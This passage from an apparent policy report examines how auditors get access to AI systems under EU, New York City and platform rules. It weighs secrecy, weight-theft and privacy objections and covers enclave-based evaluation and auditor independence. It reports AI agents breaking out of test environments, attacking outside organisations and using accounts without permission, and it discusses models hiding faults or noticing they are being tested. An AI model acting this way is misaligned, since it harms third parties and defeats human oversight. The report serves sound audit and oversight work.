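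The notified body can get access to the model itself, including its parameters, only as a last resort. It must give reasons for its request and show that it needs the model to assess conformity and that it has exhausted "all other reasonable means" and found them insufficient. EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

National authorities that police products already on the market face a similar rule. Under *Article 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they get full access to the documentation and data their tasks require. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if audits and tests based on the provider's data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". This condition is slightly easier to meet than the one for notified bodies, which requires that audits and tests have been exhausted and have proved insufficient.

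| Who examines the system | Access without trying other means first | Access only when lighter means fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Documentation, relevant data, further tests, premises | The trained model and its parameters |
| National authority | Documentation and data | Source code |
| AI Office, for a system whose provider also developed the underlying model | Documentation, data, inspections, explanations from staff, the system itself | Source code |
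| AI Office, checking whether a general-purpose model complies | Documents and answers to questions | The model, including source code |
| AI Office, investigating a general-purpose model's systemic risks | The same, and the model | Nothing further |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them.

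This order makes sense because documents take less work to read than models do to analyse, and they answer some questions that analysis cannot. The weakness is the reasoned request. An authority can easily explain why it needs to look inside a model when its tests have found something odd, but it has little to write when they have found nothing, even though a well-hidden fault would also produce a clean result. Requiring evidence of a problem before granting deeper access therefore works worst for deliberately hidden faults, which auditors limited to queries often missed in the experiments described earlier.

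The order also gives providers a reason to offer access to the model early if they are waiting for a certificate, since they lose sales while the notified body works through the lighter means. A provider whose product is already on the market has less reason to do so because it loses no sales by waiting. If each of three stages takes two months, the authority sees the code after six months, and the provider may have replaced the system by then.

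### The CV-screening tool

The rule works fairly well for the CV-screening tool. Suppose women with career breaks complain to a national authority after the Act's hiring rules take effect. The authority would start with the technical documentation, which under Annex IV must state what the system is designed to optimise for. If the vendor trained the tool to predict whom managers hired in the past, the documentation should show this.

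The authority next examines the training data. Suppose it covers 20,000 past applicants, 2,000 of whom had taken a long break, and managers hired 4% of those 2,000 and 10% of the rest. The authority then knows where the tool's penalty came from. An official can check that the tool still applies it by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the break. EU market surveillance rules let authorities buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it, so the official could pose as an employer.

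Source code would add little, because the program may be a few hundred lines that load a file of weights and print a score. Annex VII explicitly names parameters, but Article 74 mentions source code without mentioning parameters, so an authority might win access to the code and then have to argue for access to the weights.

Access is harder to get if the vendor built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, because the vendor may never have seen the weights. The July regulation requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply, and it made breaches punishable by fines. Article 75, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the authority ask the AI Office to enforce access if the authority has made "all appropriate efforts" to get information about the underlying model and failed. The AI Office then has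 30 days to pass on whatever information it considers relevant, but the authority does not get the model itself.

If the model's developer sold the same CV tool itself, the AI Office would supervise it directly, with stronger powers. Its officials could enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. Without first trying other means, they could order the company to provide access to the system and explain it, though the conditions on source code would still apply. They could also appoint outside auditors. A company that refused to cooperate could face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income for each day of delay. For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, that would be about €2.7 million a day.

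### Later dates, missing standards

None of this applies to the CV tool yet. The July regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Article 74 has applied since August 2026, so national authorities already have a right of access, but they can't use it to enforce the high-risk duties until the new dates.

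Systems already on the market on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A vendor that starts selling a CV tool to private employers in November 2027 could keep selling the same design indefinitely without a conformity assessment. If the vendor retrains the tool every month on new hiring decisions, someone will have to decide whether that counts as a significant change in design.

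The European Union said the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act relies on. In July it told the Commission to ask the European standards organisations for more standards, which would cover the AI Act and product-safety laws together. The Commission must also publish guidelines by August 2027 on how the two sets of rules interact.

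For now, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them if their existing approval covered certain requirements, including independence and technical competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The regulation lists codes for the kinds of system that a notified body can be designated to assess. Eleven are for regulated products, three are for biometrics, and others are for the underlying technology, including one that mentions agentic AI. No code covers hiring, credit or education, so no notified body would have the authority to certify a vendor's CV tool under the Act.

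### Evaluating general-purpose models

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the AI Office can now enforce the rules for providers of these models, including extra duties for the most advanced models. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

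Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model for two purposes. It can check compliance, but only after it has asked for information and found the answers insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, meaning harms on a scale that could affect the whole EU, without taking any other step first. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists may prompt such an investigation but isn't required. In both cases the Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The wording is broad enough to include fine-tuning or reading a model's activations, though the Act doesn't list either.

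Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before August the Commission had to rely on persuasion, and it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. But the AI Office may not be able to use its new right often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

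Independent evaluators get their access mainly through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on outside evaluators, and Meta didn't sign.

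Under that chapter, a company has qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. Evaluators should have adequate access, time and computing power. For example, this may include access to activations and gradients, versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days for most tests. Much of this is white-box access, with no requirement to try less intrusive methods first. But the Code qualifies this access with terms such as "adequate" and "as appropriate", which the company is the first to interpret.

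A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. This spares evaluators from repeating work on minor updates, but it relies largely on the company's own comparison of the two models, and if that comparison is wrong, a model that needed outside evaluation won't get it. The second is when the company searches early, for example by advertising for at least 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few people can do this work, so the second exception could apply often, and the company judges who is qualified. The federal FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a licensed assessor has a similar gap.

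After release, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the disclosure rules, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who finds a problem can tell the public directly, which the auditor in Illinois can't do.

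### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The Commission faced its first hard case within weeks of gaining its new powers. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations.

So far the AI Office has escalated one step at a time. Both companies gave it documents voluntarily. It judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The security questions concern whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

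On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing both companies' replies. Nobody has reported that the Commission has used Article 92 to evaluate either company's models.

The Commission may not have authority over testing, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. The July amendments did not change that exemption. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the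 interview, also reports an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission also told Tech Policy Press that a provider's duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). On that view, a company can't wait until release day to begin managing a model's risks. The Commission has also said that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a software library service. It evidently thinks that providers must report at least some accidents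 during testing.

Neither argument is secure. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the system to break into Hugging Face. The lifecycle argument is stronger for a model that the company later releases than for one it never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Tech Policy Press that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who choose to publish their models on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face may be liable under the Act despite the exemption. OpenAI's case differs because it didn't choose to let its agent out.

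Under the official's position, if a developer uses the frontier model only in-house and has no plans to release it, the Commission would get access only after an escape had affected someone in the EU. An audit is supposed to find the weak test environment before that happens.

### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City has required audits of hiring tools since July 2023, so there is some evidence of how these audits work. Under Local Law 144, employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

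The auditor needs very little access. The city's rules require selection rates and adverse impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. An auditor can calculate these from a spreadsheet of past applicants and outcomes, or from test data if there aren't enough past applicants. The law doesn't give the auditor a right to run CVs through the tool, so the minimum is less than black-box access. Even the spreadsheet can be hard to get. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 practitioners and experts, reports that auditors struggled to obtain data from employers and vendors.

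For the CV-screening tool, the employer would post a ratio of 0.9. The summary would omit the penalty for career breaks, because the rules don't include them as a category. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post 0.5 and keep using the tool, though this might lead to a discrimination claim under other laws.

Pooling data can also hide a disparity at one employer. Several employers may share one audit if each contributes its own records. Suppose the first employer's tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, so the women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.7. The second employer's tool passes 90 of 300 men and 90 of 300 women, a ratio of 1. Together they pass 140 of 400 men and 125 of 400 women, and the first employer can post the pooled ratio of 0.89.

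Few employers posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, or about 5% and 3% of employers. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that has a tool and ignores the law, which is what Wright and colleagues mean by "null compliance". Nearly all the ratios in the posted audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover their tools.

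The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of its work from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance checks. The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's statement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often didn't know that a tool had screened them, so they couldn't complain about it.

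The agency has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, and employers' lawyers expect stricter enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Neither step gives auditors more access. Better enforcement would lead to more posted ratios, but the 0.9 for the CV tool would look the same.

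### Audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act is nearly the opposite case, with deep access and better compliance but vague criteria. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must each hire and pay an independent auditor every year. Article 37 gives the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answers to oral and written questions. The auditor does not have to try less intrusive methods first. The Commission's detailed rules call for reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use.

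Auditors must also explain anything they couldn't examine, which Illinois doesn't require of its auditors. A platform can remove confidential material from the version it publishes, but it must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator.

The first reports appeared in late 2024 and covered services among the 19 that the Commission had designated in April 2023. Auditors rate compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative finding makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails on one detail of its advertising archive therefore gets the same overall result as one that fails on ten duties, and readers have to read long reports to tell them apart. In some reports, the auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, although these were the duties on which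 the public had most reason to want an independent opinion.

Access can't make up for the vague criteria that Bogen criticised. The Act asks platforms for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. Suppose a platform reports that a change to its recommendations cut teenagers' exposure to self-harm content by 20%. An auditor with all the data can establish whether the figure is right, but has no agreed standard for judging whether 20% is enough.

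These audits will soon matter more for AI. Under the July regulation, examination of an AI system that is part of a very large platform starts with the platform's risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can still investigate under the AI Act. But under the regulation's recitals, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office may therefore have to ask the company for records that another part of the Commission already holds.

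## Secrecy, security and liability objections to deep access

Most American and European access rules let developers keep some material from auditors or from the readers of their reports. Developers want this protection for trade secrets, model weights, personal data and anything a court could use against them. In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that assessors need documents, test results and sometimes "controlled model interaction". It added that developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect their training data and weights. Assessors would also have to show they can handle privileged access before getting it.

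The Forum accepts that assessors may need more than black-box access. It says an assessor who repeats a developer's tests may need a nearly identical version of the model, and that a version with limited safety training may help. It also concedes that documents show how developers intend a safeguard to work, not how it performs under stress. Limiting access to the "minimum necessary" is difficult because auditors often can't tell what they need until they have seen part of it. If the developer decides what is necessary, it can refuse the file that would have justified the next request. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent mediators to settle disputes over access quickly.

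### Trade secrets

Some of a frontier developer's most valuable knowledge would fit on one page, such as the mix of data in a training run or a change that makes training cheaper. An auditor who learns it can't forget it, and may work for a rival the following month. If the rival then catches up, the developer may never be able to prove why, so a confidentiality agreement deters only traceable leaks. Withholding the information from auditors is therefore the safest way to protect it.

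The premises of these objections are mostly sound. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies sharing an auditor may worry about information passing between them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the risks of different kinds of access after workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, as part of a Google-supported project. They rated the risk of someone rebuilding a similar model as high for access to training data and methods, but only medium for reading the model's internals. For trade secrets, then, EU law may have the order backwards when it treats access to documents and data as less intrusive than access to the model.

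If the risk of leaks ruled out deep access for auditors, it would rule it out for employees too. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk, because rival developers regularly try to recruit them. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the hardware and software behind the company's AI data centres. Developers manage this risk with contracts, monitoring and limits on who sees what. They could apply the same measures to auditors, though Casper and colleagues doubt that developers could enforce them as well against auditors without help from the law.

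Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", people who may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. A developer could similarly show its training recipe to two named auditors who agree not to work for a rival for a year, but their colleagues couldn't check their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also mention giving different auditors different parts of the company to examine, but then nobody may notice that two parts are dangerous together. Their other suggestion is to have an AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but the auditor would then depend on what the summary included.

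Secrecy also limits which AI models auditors can use in their own work. Ghanem and Al-Bander want the auditor's AI to come from a different model family than the system under audit, but a developer is unlikely to agree to send its files to a rival's servers. The auditor could instead run a freely downloadable model on a computer in the developer's offices, though that model would probably be weaker than the rival's.

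### Theft of the weights

Giving auditors access to a model's weights makes theft more likely. People with access might steal the weights or have their passwords stolen by someone who will, and a hostile government can look for the most careless among them. A thief who copies the weights has the whole product and can train away its safeguards.

How much auditors add to the risk of weight theft depends on how many employees can already copy the weights. Suppose 20 employees can, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a theft. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Adding six auditors who are each ten times as risky raises it to 7.7%. If 500 employees can copy the weights, the chance is already 39%, and the same six auditors raise it only to 43%. The objection is therefore weak unless the developer has already restricted its own staff's access.

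Leaks through outsiders do happen. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without technical limits on copying, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. An Anthropic contractor publicly exposed a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, though nobody has found evidence of misuse. In April 2026 a few members of a private chat group got into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to only about 40 companies. One member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They used the model, but there is no report that they copied its weights.

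These cases involved researchers and suppliers. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a third-party auditor leaking a frontier developer's weights or trade secrets. That is weak reassurance, because few auditors have had deep access and, as Hurel and colleagues point out, companies disclose little about security incidents involving their models. By the 3/n rule, even 50 deep audits without a leak would be consistent with a leak rate of up to 6% per audit.

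Outside testing has also harmed organisations that weren't involved in the tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had reached the public internet from two testers' systems. Irregular, a security company, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error allowed it. The made-up name of a test target matched a real website, and a model broke into that site. At the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately allowed internet access, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services without permission. Staff noticed three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. Models from Meta and Anthropic also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

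OpenAI describes no loss of its own secrets in either case. The incidents give developers good reason to inspect an auditor's test environment before providing a model with reduced safeguards, but not to withhold documents. Keeping all tests in-house wouldn't solve the problem, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own test environment.

Several precautions barely interfere with the audit. For example, Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically when the audit ends. A cap on outgoing data also helps. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte. If the auditor's computer can send out only a gigabyte a day, copying the model takes nearly three years, but test results are small enough to send immediately. The cap does not prevent someone from sending out a trade secret that fits on one page.

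### Testing internals without copying them

The calculation about 26 people assumed that auditors could copy the weights, but few tests require this. A developer can instead let auditors work on the model in a secure room at its offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. On-site work gives auditors more freedom than a remote connection, but it requires travel and may let the developer see which files they open.

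Remote auditors can get de facto white-box access through a custom interface to the developer's servers, but such an interface can reveal the model's weights even if it never returns them directly. Suppose one unit in a model computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the auditor can see the inputs x₁ and x₂ and the output y. Two examples with sufficiently different inputs give two equations, which the auditor can solve for both weights. A layer with 8,192 inputs needs 8,192 such examples, and a language model produces one for each token (a word or part of a word). In principle, if the interface returned exact values, a document of about 6,000 words could reveal the layer's weights. The developer therefore has reason to limit which activations leave its servers, but it would need a different reason to stop the auditor from computing with them there.

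Suppose the auditor of the in-house frontier model wants to know whether the model internally represents that someone is testing it. The arrangement below combines mock models, which Casper and colleagues discuss, with a procedure from *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) that is designed to hide the model from the auditor and the test from the developer.

1. The developer gives the auditor a mock model with the same structure as the real one but meaningless weights. The auditor uses it to write and debug a program that records activations and trains a probe to recognise tests.
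2. They agree on what the program may release, such as the probe's accuracy at each layer and its score for each prompt, but no activations or weights.
3. One of them starts a secure enclave, a protected environment on a server whose chip encrypts everything in memory. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running there. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches software it trusts before sending anything.
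4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the prompts and the probe program. Either side may black out parts of its code, but those parts can then call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the encryption key.

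The auditor has tested the model's activations without seeing its weights, and the developer hasn't seen the test prompts. But the auditor doesn't know whether the developer uploaded the model its staff use. To check, the auditor would have to compare the fingerprint of the uploaded weights with that of the weights on the developer's own servers.

So far the technology has worked in easier cases. Anthropic's 2024 trial with the UK AI Security Institute used only GPT-2, an old public model, and a few public biology questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In August 2026 Google announced the first such evaluation of a proprietary model, in which AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute sent secret prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This small model ran on a single chip,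 and the testers saw its answers but didn't examine its activations. Trask and colleagues say the largest models will need many connected chips.

An enclave keeps data secret as long as the server's host and the chip's maker don't conspire. In the pilot, Google was both the host and the developer under test. Google's services signed and checked the fingerprints, and the team found it too difficult to open all the code that runs Gemini to inspection. AVERI knowingly accepted this, which meant trusting Google with part of the protection for its prompts. Enclave software can also have ordinary faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues in one such system, eight of them serious. One would have let a malicious insider at Meta load harmful code after the system had taken its fingerprint.

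Enclaves also protect the auditor's secrets, which get less attention than the developer's. Test questions can end up in training data even by accident, and Trask and colleagues cite a study that found signs of such leakage in about half of 31 models. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google write that previously either the evaluator had to expose its prompts or the developer had to hand over its weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. A developer that takes confidentiality seriously should therefore accept limits on what it can see of the audit.

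### Personal data

Training data and chat logs can contain medical details, private quarrels and other people's names. People gave that information to a website or a chatbot, not to an auditor, and they have no say in the audit. Even with names removed, a job title and a home town can be enough to identify someone. Privacy law also restricts who may see some datasets. Developers can therefore argue that they have a duty to refuse access, even to auditors they trust.

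This is a good argument against handing over complete logs, but auditors can answer many questions with counts alone. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes software from OpenMined that combines enclaves with methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that no one person's data changes them much. In a common version, the noise in a count has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.5, the reported count is typically off by about 3.

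For the CV-screening tool, it doesn't matter if a count of 2,000 applicants with career breaks is off by 3. But an auditor checking whether a frontier model gave anyone working instructions for a weapon last year has to tell one case from none. Differential privacy makes that impossible because it hides single events.

A better method for rare events is to have a program search the logs on the developer's servers and let a vetted auditor read the few conversations it flags, with codes in place of names. Each person must keep the same code throughout, because if someone is user 17 in one chat and user 52 in the next, the auditor can't see that they split a dangerous request into ten harmless ones. For the CV tool, the vendor could replace applicants' names with codes and barely affect the audit, but if it also removed their employment dates for privacy, the auditor couldn't see the career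 breaks and would miss the finding. The program might also fail to flag relevant conversations, so the auditor should be able to choose the search terms and read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag.

### Audit findings in court

Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A deep audit records weaknesses that the company may never have written down, and people who sue the company may be able to obtain that record. A company that knew about a weakness and hadn't fixed it may then look worse in court than one that never checked for it. Managers and engineers therefore have a reason to keep the auditor from finding weaknesses.

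This objection is weak against compliance audits in general, because one of their purposes is to tell the regulator about violations. Cooley also sees legal benefits, since an audit can catch a weakness before it leads to a lawsuit. The objection is stronger against interviews. Auditors rely on engineers to volunteer, for example, that an approval step is a formality, and an engineer who expects to be quoted in court may not say so.

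Legal privilege is the usual answer to the liability objection. American courts generally can't force a company to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, so some companies have their lawyers commission sensitive investigations. Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege in their audits. But privilege covers communications and not the facts in them, and a company usually loses it by giving the document to outsiders. It is therefore a poor fit for a report that the law requires the company to publish. A fully privileged audit might help the company fix its problems, but outsiders would learn nothing from it, and the lawyers could influence what the auditor writes down.

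The developer can avoid most of this by getting separate, privileged legal advice on the findings, while the audit itself stays open to regulators. Lawmakers could also let regulators read an auditor's interview notes but bar private plaintiffs from using them. Engineers might then speak more freely, but injured people would lose a source of evidence.

An unfixed security flaw is a legitimate reason to remove text from the public version. If the text is replaced with a note such as "describes an open security flaw, to be published after repair" instead of a black bar, readers can see what kind of information is missing and when to expect it. They still can't check the reason themselves, so someone outside the company has to see the full text and be able to object.

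### Restrictions that slow an audit and restrictions that defeat it

The same restriction can be a nuisance or fatal, depending on what comes with it.

| Restriction | Only slows the auditor if | Prevents or hides a finding if |
|---|---|---|
| Reading on site | The auditor has search tools and enough time | The auditor can read only a small sample by hand |
| No notes | The auditor can view related records side by side | The auditor has to compare records from memory |
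| No copies | The developer must keep the originals and can't alter them unnoticed | The developer can delete or change the only copy |
| Approval of test code | Approval takes hours | Approval takes days, or the developer can refuse a test without review |
| Security vetting of auditors | A neutral body does it before the audit | The developer can use it to exclude critics |
| Agreed outputs only | The auditor can request more detail when a result looks odd | The developer fixes the list before the first test |

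A ban on notes matters most when the evidence is a contradiction between two records. Suppose the auditor of the in-house frontier model reads 40 safety test results in the morning and the memo that approved the model for internal use in the afternoon. The memo gives one score as 52%, but the test record gives it as 58%. An auditor with notes would spot this in minutes, while one without notes might feel that something was wrong but be unable to say what. Letting auditors read both documents side by side, or take notes that stay in the building, would solve the problem.

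Copying bans do more harm after the audit than during it. Accountants keep working papers so that another experienced accountant can follow how they reached a conclusion. If every record stays with the developer, a second auditor or a regulator must rely on the first auditor's account of what it contained. A simple remedy is to let the auditor leave with a digital fingerprint of each file, as enclaves use for software. The fingerprint of a long document reveals practically nothing about its contents, but changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. A regulator who later demands the file can check that it is the one the auditor saw. The developer must also promise to keep the files, because a fingerprint can't restore a deleted file.

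Delay becomes a barrier when the audit has a fixed end date. Trask and colleagues report that the enclave adds less than 5% to computing time and that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. If each review takes three working days, a 20-day evaluation allows six rounds of tests. Six rounds are enough for a planned set of questions, but auditors looking for a hidden fault often choose each test based on the last result and may need dozens of rounds. The developer could approve a set of tools once, let the auditor use them freely inside the enclave, and check only what leaves it.

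A confidentiality agreement does the most damage when it prevents an auditor from disclosing limits on their access. If a developer refuses access to the permission logs and the auditor may not say so, the auditor can still truthfully write that they found no unauthorised permissions, and readers will take this as evidence that there were none.

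## Auditor independence, competence and embedded evaluators

An auditor may leave a finding out of a report even when no contract forbids publishing it. Auditors who want to return next year depend on the developer for access, and many also depend on it for fees. Suppose an auditor with deep access finds 60% of a developer's serious faults but reports only half of them for fear of losing that access, so readers learn of 30% of the faults. An auditor with less access who finds 40% and reports 90% of them tells readers about 36%.

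METR admitted to a mild form of this pressure after it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) says in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that the investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stand by its conclusions. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, so the pressure came from METR's need for access.

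### Who pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on auditors' fees comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, although 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and the plants polluted less.

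The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much. They are much harder to copy in AI, because a second team can't repeat a judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate as easily as it can take another reading from the same chimney.

Anthropic pays one of its outside evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, but not another. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic also said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In December 2025, the two firms announced a joint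 business group to sell Claude to large companies, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it, so a damning evaluation could also hurt Accenture's sales.

METR gets no fee from Anthropic. It refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. This funding protects it from a developer that threatens to stop paying, but few other evaluators could raise as much, and donors can change their minds.

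A pooled levy would charge all developers and let a separate body choose and pay their auditors. A 0.02% levy on combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $20 million a year. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that could buy ten audits at AAL-2, the level closest to an ordinary financial audit, even at twice the minimum price. Developers could no longer threaten to hire a different auditor, though they could lobby over the size of the levy or who runs the body. The body would also need to be able to judge whether auditors are competent.

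Governments can pay auditors from general taxation, as Britain does with the AI Security Institute. Developers then have no say over the budget, but the ministers who do may want those developers to open offices in their country or supply models to its armed forces. Publicly funded auditors also have no right of access unless a law grants it.

Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large American banks. Those examiners work for public agencies that can compel a bank to hand over its records, and the bank can't remove them. Even they can become too close to the banks they examine. A review the New York Fed commissioned in 2009 found that the Fed's own supervisors deferred too much to banks. Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, said the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The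 Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

### Enron and Boeing

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had plenty of access to Enron, the energy company it audited. Its staff had permanent offices in Enron's Houston headquarters, and some of Enron's finance staff had previously worked for Andersen. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

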